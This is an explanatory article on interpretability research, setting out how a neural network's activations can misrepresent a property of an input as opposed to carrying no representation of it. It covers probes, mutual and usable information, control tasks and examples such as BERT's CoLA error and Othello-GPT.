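# Misrepresentation in neural network activations: how a representation can be wrong about an input, and how this differs from having no representation

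## Activations, properties, probes and interventions

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers often explain what a network does by what its activations represent, such as that the subject of a sentence is plural or that a review is favourable. An activation misrepresents an input when it represents something false about it. This differs from having no representation, where the activations carry no information about the property, although either can cause the same wrong answer.

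Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew this distinction for language models and illustrated it with an invented error by BERT, a model Google released in 2018. In the example, BERT has been further trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of about 10,000 English sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A small classifier at the end of the network uses BERT's final activations to compute a probability for each label. BERT mistakenly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, whereas a copy of the corpus on Hugging Face lists it as acceptable.

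A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, when in this sentence it is a noun. The suggestion is natural, since the word can be either, but it presupposes that something inside BERT represents parts of speech. If nothing does, BERT made no mistake about the word's part of speech, and its wrong answer has some other cause. Harding argues that the researcher's explanation could be true or false, and that nobody can find out which without an account of what it is for a network to represent a word as a verb. She does not claim that BERT makes this error or that the explanation is a good one.

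### The setting

Harding describes the network as a system S that performs a task D. The task is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A cut somewhere in the middle of the network divides it into two functions. The upstream system takes an input s and produces an activation vector h(s), which is a list of real numbers of fixed length. The downstream system takes h(s) and produces the output S(s):

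s → h(s) → S(s)

In the example, s is a sentence and S(s) is the pair of probabilities for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". An output is better the more probability it puts on CoLA's label. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) split a network in the same way for a different purpose and point out that the split fits a wide range of practical architectures.

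The researcher chooses where to make the cut. BERT, like most language models since, is a transformer. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. A typical h(s) is the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the token "waltzes" halfway up the smaller BERT's 12 layers. The layers below the cut are then the upstream system, and the layers above it, together with the classifier, are the downstream system. This is a slight simplification, because the upper layers also receive the vectors at all the other positions. A finding about one h(s) therefore applies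 only to that component, and other parts of the network may contain information that it lacks.

Harding writes the property in question as Z and treats it as a finite set of labels. For "waltzes", the labels are the parts of speech, and the true label is noun. Each input has a true label distribution, which assigns a probability to each label. For "waltzes", this distribution gives noun a probability of 1. In a second invented example, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and outputs that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it outputs that the doctor was unwell. The hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. The sentence leaves the doctor's gender open, so a probability distribution is easier to defend than a single true label.

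One more piece of notation matters a good deal later. The pattern of activations, h(D), is the set of activation vectors for all the inputs of the task:

h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

Information about a property belongs to this pattern, not to any single vector in it, because information here means statistical dependence, and a fixed vector cannot vary with the property.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can record every number in h(s) and know exactly what arithmetic the downstream system will do with it without knowing whether any of it concerns nouns and verbs. To find out, they usually start with a probe, a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes in h(s) and predicts a probability for each label of the property. They run the network on many inputs with known labels, store the activation vectors, and train the probe to predict each vector's label. Training minimises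 cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the true label, and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on vectors from inputs that were not used in training. If it still predicts well, the activations carry information about the property.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained a linear probe and a small non-linear probe on residual-stream vectors from each layer of 25 transformers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were trained to predict a word's inflection (whether it is plural, or past tense) and its lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked"). On English words, the linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths.

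A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which word goes with which label. To test for this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels as a control. The inflection probes' accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control's. The lexeme probes scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the English models, but this was barely higher than the control, so most of their apparent success came from surface regularities.

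A probe that passes such a check still shows only a correlation, as Li and Subramani say of their own. The downstream system may not use the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers replace h(s) with an altered vector, run the downstream system on it, and compare the new output with the old. In activation patching, a common form of this intervention, the replacement is the vector the network produced for another input.

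*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a toy circuit for a task with two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" when both pairs match or neither does. The variable B₁ equals 1 when the shapes are the same, and B₂ equals 1 when the faces have the same expression. The circuit outputs "yes" when B₁ and B₂ are equal. Suppose both faces smile, so B₂ is 1, and an experimenter forces B₂ to 0 without intervening on anything else. The answer flips and becomes wrong, because B₂ now has the value it normally has when the expressions differ, and the rest of the circuit processes the input as if they did.

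Real networks seldom keep a property in a single variable, so experimenters have to work with directions in the space of activations. Li and Subramani computed the difference between the average vector for words in "-ing" and the average vector for words in "-ed", added a multiple of it to the vector for a word like "jumped", and checked whether their own probe now classified the word as an "-ing" form. In most of the models it did, even when the multiple was moderate. They did not measure what the models went on to write, so the experiment shows that the probe's output is easy to change, but not whether the network's behaviour would change too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) documents a further problem across a wide range of methods, which is that altered vectors often fall outside the range that the network produces by itself.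 Sometimes this is harmless, and sometimes it triggers behaviour that misleads the experimenter about how the network normally works.

### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning papers commonly use "representation" for any internal activation. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), for example, applies it to a network's activations taken together. Calling activations a representation in this loose sense does not imply that they stand for anything.

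"BERT represented 'waltzes' as a verb" might explain an error only in a more demanding sense of "represented". In this sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for a property of the input and helps explain the system's behaviour. Harding connects this with the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. She draws on the theory of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who describes representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to serve some task or function. These accounts describe parts of a system and do not require the system to have consciousness or beliefs.

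Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add a standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that has the causal effects, and its content, what that item stands for. Researchers often switch between the two when they speak of a network's "features". For Harding, the natural vehicle in a neural network is the pattern of activations h(D).

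Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the loose sense of "representation" is too broad to be theoretically interesting, because every causal step between input and output qualifies. The loose sense is also a problem for studying errors. Every input produces activations, so every input would have a representation, and none could ever be absent. A representation also couldn't be wrong, because it would be whatever vector the earlier computations produced. Both diagnoses of the "waltzes" error need the explanatory sense, so we use "representation" in that sense from here on.

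Harding offers three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations h(D) represents a property. The first, Information, is that the pattern carries information about the property. The second, Use, is that the system uses this information to perform the task. The third, Misrepresentation, is that an activation vector h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of some input s. A network that happens never to err could still meet this third criterion. Harding includes it because people who study language models want to explain failures as well as successes.

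She presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because rival theories will specify them differently. In a footnote, she allows that language researchers may in practice treat them as a rough definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) do so in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they change the third criterion. Their version is met if an experimenter can make the model misidentify its input by patching in information from another input. This tests for errors induced from outside, like the forced value of B₂, whereas the error about "waltzes" would be one the network made unaided.

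Yetman rejects the third criterion because he sees no reason to make the possibility of error a test for being a representation. He imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so inaccuracy alone does not explain failure. The example shows that a largely false map can serve a particular driver well, but Yetman also assumes in it that the map is largely false. His objection is about which criteria belong on the list, and it does not answer the question about "waltzes".

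### Two diagnoses of the "waltzes" error

Suppose first that the vectors at some layer carry information about part of speech across the CoLA sentences, and that the layers above rely on it to judge grammaticality. On this sentence, the upstream system produced a vector of the kind that usually goes with a verb. The downstream system then processed the sentence as though "danced" and "waltzes" were two verbs in a row with nothing to join them, which would be ungrammatical and so would explain the wrong output. This is the diagnosis of misrepresentation. If it is correct, an edit that moves h(s) towards the reading "noun" without changing its other contents should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical".

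The rival diagnosis is that the representation is absent. On this view, the vectors at that point in the network carry no information about part of speech for any of the sentences, so h(s) contains no representation of the part of speech of "waltzes" that could be wrong or that an edit could correct. The error would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the rarity of the phrase "danced waltzes" in the text that BERT learned from.

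Complete absence seems unlikely for a property as basic as part of speech. Li and Subramani could read inflection, a closely related property, from every layer of the models they tested, including BERT. But this result does not establish misrepresentation. The information might be present but unused in the judgement, or the vector might correctly mark "waltzes" as a noun and the error might occur later in the model. Absence is also a claim about all the inputs of the task, so inspecting the vector for this sentence alone could not confirm it or rule it out.

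## What it means for activations to carry no information about a property

The competing explanation for the "waltzes" error was that BERT's activations carry no information about part of speech. Testing this requires a measure of information that can be zero. Harding and Yetman both use mutual information, which measures how much learning the activation vector reduces uncertainty about a property.

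### Mutual information and the probe bound

Draw an input at random from the task, and let Z be its label and h its activation vector. If each label z turns up with probability p(z), the uncertainty about Z is its entropy, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally common labels give an entropy of 1 bit, and a property with only one label has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the vector. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

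I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The mutual information I(Z;h) is zero exactly when the label Z and the activation vector h are statistically independent, and it can never exceed H(Z), the entropy of the label. For Yetman, any amount above zero counts as carrying information, although he expects real systems to rely on much more. Harding requires a sufficiently high amount. In the strict sense, information about the property is absent when I(Z;h) is zero.

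Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, because that would take the true probability of every label given every possible vector. A probe puts an upper limit on it. The probe's cross-entropy loss L is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gives to the true label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that this loss has two parts:

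L = H(Z|h) + the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones

The divergence (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, so L is at least as large as H(Z|h). It follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Suppose a property has two equally common labels and a probe reaches a loss of 0.6 bits on held-out inputs. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits about the property, and could carry as much as 1 bit. Most software reports the loss in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The loss has to come from held-out inputs because a large probe can memorise the labels of its training vectors and push its loss on them close to zero.

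Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to a multilingual version of BERT. For each language, they trained 50 probes to predict part of speech and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss on the test set was 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or about 94% of the tags' entropy.

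The bound depends on the probe's probabilities as well as its guesses. Suppose a probe for two balanced labels is right 90% of the time but always gives its guess a probability of 0.9999. Its few errors raise its average loss to about 1.3 bits, so the bound is −0.3 bits, which is useless because information can't be negative. If the same probe is rescaled to give its guesses a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.47 bits and the bound rises to 0.53, even though the activations haven't changed.

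### What a failed probe shows

A low loss proves that the information is there. A high loss may come from the vectors leaving the label uncertain or from the probe matching the true probabilities poorly, so it does not prove that the information is missing.

For example, the correct answer in the toy circuit from the previous section is "yes" when the variables B₁ and B₂ are equal. Let the activation vector be the pair (B₁, B₂), with each variable equal to 0 or 1 at random, and let the property be whether they match. The vector determines the property, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0). The probe minimizes its loss by giving each label a probability of 0.5. That loss is exactly 1 bit, so the probe's lower bound on the mutual information is zero.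 A probe with one small hidden layer can reduce the loss almost to zero.

Failed probes can't prove that activations carry no information at all about a property, because a different probe might succeed. The proof has to come from something else, such as the network's architecture or the way the experimenter built the inputs. For example, suppose a model reads from left to right, as GPT-3 does, and is given sentences of the form "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", in which the experimenter chooses "she" or "he" by tossing a coin. The vector at "patient" depends only on the words up to that point, so it is independent of the pronoun, and the mutual information between the two is zero regardless of any probe's results.

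### Why the question needs more than one vector

Mutual information is defined over the whole pattern of activations across inputs, and it is trivially zero for a single vector. Harding compares a vector to a message, which is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and that way of decoding has to come from the whole pattern.

Once a researcher has trained a probe on the pattern, it makes sense to score a single vector relative to that probe. Harding's score is the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, which measures how confident the prediction is. If the only labels are noun and verb and the probe gives "waltzes" a 0.9 probability of being a verb, the score is −0.47, on a scale from −1 (both labels equally likely) to 0 (certain). The score would be the same if the probe gave "noun" a probability of 0.9, so a vector can score well even when the prediction is wrong. *Pointwise*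 usable information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses, takes the true label into account by comparing the probability that a decoder gives that label with and without the vector. If the probability is 0.5 without the vector and 0.1 with it, the score is log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5, or about −2.3 bits, which is negative because the vector makes the decoder's prediction worse.

Neither score is enough by itself to show that activations carry no information about a property. The prediction for "waltzes" could be uncertain even if the activations generally carry a lot of part-of-speech information and are unclear only in this case.

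### Activations that preserve the whole input

Strict absence faces a more serious difficulty, which is that it hardly ever occurs. The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information. The activations are a function of the text s, so

I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

Suppose that no two texts produce the same activations. One could then, in principle, recover the text from the activations. Recovering the text is also a computation, so the inequality applies in the other direction too, and the activations must carry exactly as much information about the property as the text does. If the text determines the property, the activations carry all H(Z) bits about it.

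Pimentel and colleagues made this argument for BERT in 2020. They assumed that each combination of sentence and position gives a unique vector, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two are extremely unlikely to match exactly. They concluded that we can learn about language from a perfect syntax probe but not about the network, since BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

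*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right kind behind most current language models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent with standard step sizes cannot move randomly initialised weights into the zero-probability set.

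They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none at any layer among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision only if the distance was below 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The proof does not cover quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits, but they found no collisions in the quantised models they tested either. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

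The theorem also holds for untrained networks. A transformer with random weights therefore carries full information about any sentence's parts of speech, sentiment and subject number when the text determines them, even though it cannot use that information. Measuring strict information cannot show whether a network has learned anything about grammar.

This changes the rival diagnosis of the "waltzes" error, which is that the information was absent. BERT is not a decoder-only model, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the uniqueness assumption is hard to doubt for BERT. The sentence determines that "waltzes" is a noun, so the vector at that word almost certainly does too. Anyone who still favours absence must mean something weaker, such as that the layers above could not extract the information.

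### Usable information

The usual remedy is to limit what the decoder can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the message carries full information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but the message is useless to a reader who cannot break it.

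Their definition fixes a class of decoders V, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Z|h) be the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach when it sees the vector, and H_V(Z) the lowest it can reach without it. The usable information is

I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, but for smaller classes it can be much lower. In the toy circuit, the pair (B₁, B₂) has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer but 0 bits of usable information for linear decoders. If a later layer computes whether B₁ and B₂ are equal and stores the result as a third number, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. Computation can create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) choose usable information as their measure for this reason, noting in *When Do Internal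 Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that it is "not vacuous for deterministic networks".

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is generally difficult to compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adopts it partly for this reason. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a class of decoders of limited complexity, the error of an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. If a researcher has searched the class thoroughly with enough data and the best decoder does no better than guessing, the failed probe is therefore real evidence that the activations contain little or no usable information for that class.

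Absence in this weaker sense depends on the class of probes considered. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but were still wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained copy. A researcher who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that the network does not represent the board.

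That conclusion would have been wrong even for linear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and found that the board state was linearly represented. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of linear probes at 62–75% with the old labels and 99% with the new ones. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so, as in the toy circuit, its colour depends on whether two variables match, which a linear probe cannot compute. A finding of no usable information therefore depends on the labels as well as the decoders.

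Linear probes can also fail for other reasons. Lee and colleagues list properties that networks arrange in curves instead of along straight lines, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even the identity of the input token becomes hard to read linearly in the middle layers, then partly readable again in later layers. In a left-to-right model, the later vectors at a position can receive that token's identity only through the middle vectors at the same position, so the middle vectors must have contained it.

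If one decoder cannot read a property from activations, more powerful decoders may fail too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, the model's own output layer could not read the correct answer from the activations at any depth, yet adding a fixed "function vector" to the activations made the model produce it. A two-layer probe could read the answer in five of these ten cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried could read it in the other five. Those five cases do not prove that the activations contained hidden information in a useful form, because the added vector may cause later layers to work out an answer that the unaltered activations had not yet made explicit.

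Harding proposes choosing a class of probes that are plausible stand-ins for how the downstream system decodes the information. She suggests preferring linear probes and the smallest probes that suffice, but treats both rules as open to revision. The case for linear probes is strongest at the last layer, where only a linear map to the output remains. At a middle layer, the downstream system includes several non-linear layers, so a linear probe's failure is much weaker evidence about what they could extract.

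*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines Cloe, a model converted so that its weights take only three values. A linear probe on the final layer picked the right answer to four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark 44% of the time on the original model and 26% on Cloe, where guessing gives 25%. The paper infers that the information is "substantially absent" from Cloe's representation. This is well supported for linearly usable information at the final layer, especially since the result on the original model shows that the probe can succeed. It does not establish that the information is absent in the strict sense, because Cloe's vectors may well still identify each question, and with it the correct answer.

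### Control tasks, probe size and sample size

A probe's success can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the property from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check that Li and Subramani later used. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging uses random labels drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

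They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, since learning parts of speech took fewer examples than memorising random tags.

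Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and that the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, since it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They are right about mutual information, because a probe of any size shows that the information is there if its held-out loss is below H(Z). Selectivity matters for the different claim that the information is in a form the rest of the network could easily use, since a large probe may be doing computation that the network never does.

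Control tasks are an imperfect check even on that claim. They assume that only the probe could have learned the random tags, but the tags depend on the word, and the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which gets labels by prompting the model, scored 74% on a random part-of-speech task, although other tests suggested that the method had little capacity to learn. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a part-of-speech probe may identify the word and predict its usual category, in which case high accuracy reflects information about words and not about grammar. That accuracy would not show that the activations distinguish the noun "waltzes" from the verb.

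The remedy is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Because earlier states succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Nadaf's control task likewise ruled out six apparent successes on an object-colour task, where probes had scored above 0.82 by exploiting how common each colour was.

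None of these checks makes a probe's failure evidence that the activations lack information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe exploited. When a probe fails, the useful check is a positive control, which involves planting the property in artificial activations and testing whether the probe finds it. The Cloe probe passed such a test with 100% accuracy, but the planted signal was linear, so the test could not show how the probe would perform on nonlinear signals.

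With too little training data, a probe can underestimate the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. If BERT's vectors are unique, they determine the word, so they must carry at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish, because limited training data left the BERT probes further from the true probabilities. A shortfall of a tenth of a bit can therefore be an artefact of the estimate. If a probe's held-out loss is still falling as one adds examples, its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

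### Four things that people call absence

The claim that a network "has no representation" of a property could mean any of four things, each with different consequences for explaining an error.

| Situation | Mutual information | Usable information | Consequence for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property does not vary across the task | Zero | Zero | Nothing follows until one tests inputs on which it varies |
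| The input does not settle the property | No more than the text carries, possibly zero | Possibly zero | The network could not have read the label off the input |
| The information is present but the chosen decoders cannot extract it | Above zero | Zero for that class | The network may not have computed the property in a usable form |
| The information is extractable but unused | Above zero | Above zero | Correcting it would leave the output unchanged |

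If every test sentence had a noun in the relevant position, H(Z) would be zero and so would the mutual information, even if the network distinguished parts of speech very well. A probe that always answered "noun" would be 100% accurate, but this would not be evidence that the activations encode part of speech. The problem is milder but still present when 99% of the words are nouns, since the entropy is only 0.08 bits and always answering "noun" gives 99% accuracy.

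Harding's sentence about the doctor does not determine the doctor's gender, so no decoder could recover it from that input, and a better network would not help. The activations may still carry plenty of information about gender across other sentences that do determine it.

Villuri and colleagues give a clear case of information that is present but not extractable. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read a list of moves by an ant on a grid ("move 3 units left") and a claim about where the ant ended up. The moves determine whether the claim is true. But on paths of four to six moves, linear probes could barely tell true claims from false ones, scoring 0.58 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.70 on paths of two or three moves. This suggests that the model partly works out the short paths but not the long ones. Villuri and colleagues call the long-path result absence, which they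 define by what is linearly decodable. It is absence only in the weaker sense, since adding up the moves would give the answer.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate unused information with a rat in a maze, whose brain may encode the texture of the walls in an easily decodable form without using it to find the food. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with different numbers of layers and found that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer model, but that this model, unlike a four-layer one, did not use the information to choose its next move. The probes gave similar results on the first layer of both models, so telling them apart required interventions on the activations.

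## What it means for an activation vector to be wrong

Misrepresentation is an error on one input, whereas the absence of a representation is a fact about a network's activations across a whole task. The error is possible only if the vectors match the true labels on other inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of a mental representation that applies to all cats and only to cats. Labelling a dog with it is a mistake because the representation still means "cat" in that case. Likewise, BERT can only have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb if its vector for the word was of a kind that generally stands for verbs.

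### Harding's definition

Harding's account of misrepresentation has three parts. A vector h(s) misrepresents a property of the input s when:

1. the pattern of activations h(D) carries information about the property;
2. the downstream system interprets h(s) as assigning a certain label to s;
3. that label is not the true one.

The first condition rules out absence. The second is the hardest to apply, because the downstream system only does arithmetic and never produces an explicit part-of-speech label. Harding explains this condition through behaviour: when the downstream system uses an incorrect representation in the usual way, it processes the input as though the input had a label it lacks. Baker and colleagues describe a similar idea with a robot hand that grasps at thin air. The state to look for is the one whose effects would have been appropriate if an object had been there. For "waltzes",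 that state would be a vector that makes BERT's upper layers treat the sentence as they treat sentences with a verb in that position.

To make this testable, Harding uses probes that could plausibly stand in for the downstream system. The system counts as interpreting h(s) as "verb" if every successful probe of this kind predicts "verb" from h(s). A single probe is not enough because it might rely on information the network doesn't use. Nobody can train every plausible probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

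The third condition assumes that there is a true label, so that a reading can be false and not just different from a linguist's. Harding satisfies this assumption by stipulating the task and its labels. In her full version, the vector misrepresents the property if the downstream system interprets it as giving a label distribution other than the true one. For the sentence that leaves the doctor's gender open, if the true distribution is 50% male and 50% female, a reading of 95% male is wrong even though the doctor may well be a man.

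Taken literally, the distribution version counts too much as misrepresentation, because even a reading of 98% noun for "waltzes" differs from the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Harding uses to compare distributions, is 0.03 bits for that reading and 3.3 bits for a reading of 10% noun, but Harding sets no cut-off. Where there is a single true label, it makes sense to call a reading a misrepresentation only when it gives a false label a clearly higher probability than the true one.

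### Confidence and truth

Harding's confidence score for a single vector depends only on the probability g(z) that a probe g gives to each label z:

−H(g) = Σ g(z) log₂ g(z)

The true label does not appear in the formula.

Harding deliberately leaves truth out of the score. She needs the score to test whether the network uses the information, by making the probes less certain about a vector and checking whether the output gets worse. That test depends on how definite the prediction is. She describes the prediction as a guess based on a correlation that holds across the task. A definite guess can be false, in which case the vector's content is definite but wrong. If true predictions also scored higher, the score could not separate how definite the content is from whether it is correct.

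*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced a pointwise measure that uses the true label. The paper applied it to texts, not to activations, by comparing models fine-tuned with and without the input. In the CoLA dataset, for example, "Wash you!", labelled ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits because BERT gave the correct label a much lower probability with the sentence than without it.

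A negative score does not always mean that the model is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring CoLA sentences were mislabelled in the corpus. The score can also be negative when the prediction is right. Suppose 70% of the words in a task are nouns, so the best guess without the vector gives "noun" a probability of 0.7. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.6 for a word that is a noun, it picks the right label but scores log₂ 0.6 − log₂ 0.7, or −0.22 bits.

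### An example with 1,000 words

A pattern can be informative even when some of its vectors are false. In an invented example, a task has 500 nouns and 500 verbs. The downstream system reads 95% of the vectors correctly, but treats 25 nouns as verbs and 25 verbs as nouns. For simplicity, the vectors carry no information about part of speech beyond these readings.

Before anyone looks at a vector, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Some uncertainty remains afterwards, because one reading in 20 is false:

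H(Z|h) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

I(Z;h) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

The pattern therefore carries about 0.71 bits about part of speech, and 50 of its vectors misrepresent their words.

If a probe recovers each reading and gives it a probability of 0.95, Harding's score is −0.29 for all 1,000 vectors, including the 50 false ones. The pointwise score, by contrast, is 0.93 bits for a correct reading, which raises the probability of the true label from 0.5 to 0.95, and −3.32 bits for a false reading, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05. The average over the 950 correct and 50 false readings is again 0.71 bits.

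If the system were right only 50% of the time, the conditional entropy would be 1 bit and the mutual information would be zero. There would be 500 mismatches, but none would be a misrepresentation, because the supposed "verb" reading would be as common among nouns as among verbs and there would be no reason to think it stood for verbs.

The information falls quickly between these two cases, to 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%. Harding doesn't say how much information is enough, so no sharp line separates a very poor representation from none. At 5% accuracy the information would be back at 0.71 bits, because swapping the two names would make the readings right 95% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the number of bits alone which readings are false.

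### Five cases that resemble misrepresentation

A wrong answer, or a wrong prediction by a probe, is not enough to establish that a false representation caused an error. Five other situations can look much the same:

| Case | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain vector | The reading of "waltzes" is 50% noun and 50% verb | No false label comes out ahead |
| Correct vector, misused downstream | A probe can tell true negated statements from false ones, but the model's answers are poor | The vector already carries the true label |
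| Error by the probe alone | A probe trained on plain statements misjudges negated ones that the model gets right | The model does not act on the probe's label |
| Correct vector for a correlated property | A "truth" probe responds to whether a city and a country belong together | The vector is right about what it represents |
| Harmless false state | BERT takes "waltzes" for a verb in a sentence that is ungrammatical anyway | The reading is false but causes no error |

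An uncertain vector can lead to the same wrong answer as a false one, and Harding's test for misrepresentation would not distinguish them. The test uses a corrective intervention, moving the vector towards the true label and checking whether the output improves. Moving the vector for "waltzes" towards "noun" could improve the output whether the vector was originally uncertain between "noun" and "verb" or clearly encoded "verb". To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check what the probes predicted before the edit.

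*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports real examples of the next three cases. The study asked six language models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. It tested both the base models, which had only been pretrained, and the versions their developers had further trained as assistants. In all six base models, linear probes at the last position of the prompt separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but the models' answers often separated them much less well. The base version of OLMo 2 had a sensitivity score of 0.80, which corresponds to ranking a random true statement above a random false one about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. The base version of Apertus did so only about 27% of the time, so it usually ranked the false statement higher.

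Judged by the probes, these vectors were correct and the later layers failed to use them properly. Under Harding's behavioural wording, however, Apertus's vectors count as wrong if its later layers regularly process true negated statements as though they were false, because that is how those layers usually interact with the vectors. The two versions of her second condition lead to different conclusions here because accurate probes are poor proxies for a system that decodes the information badly.

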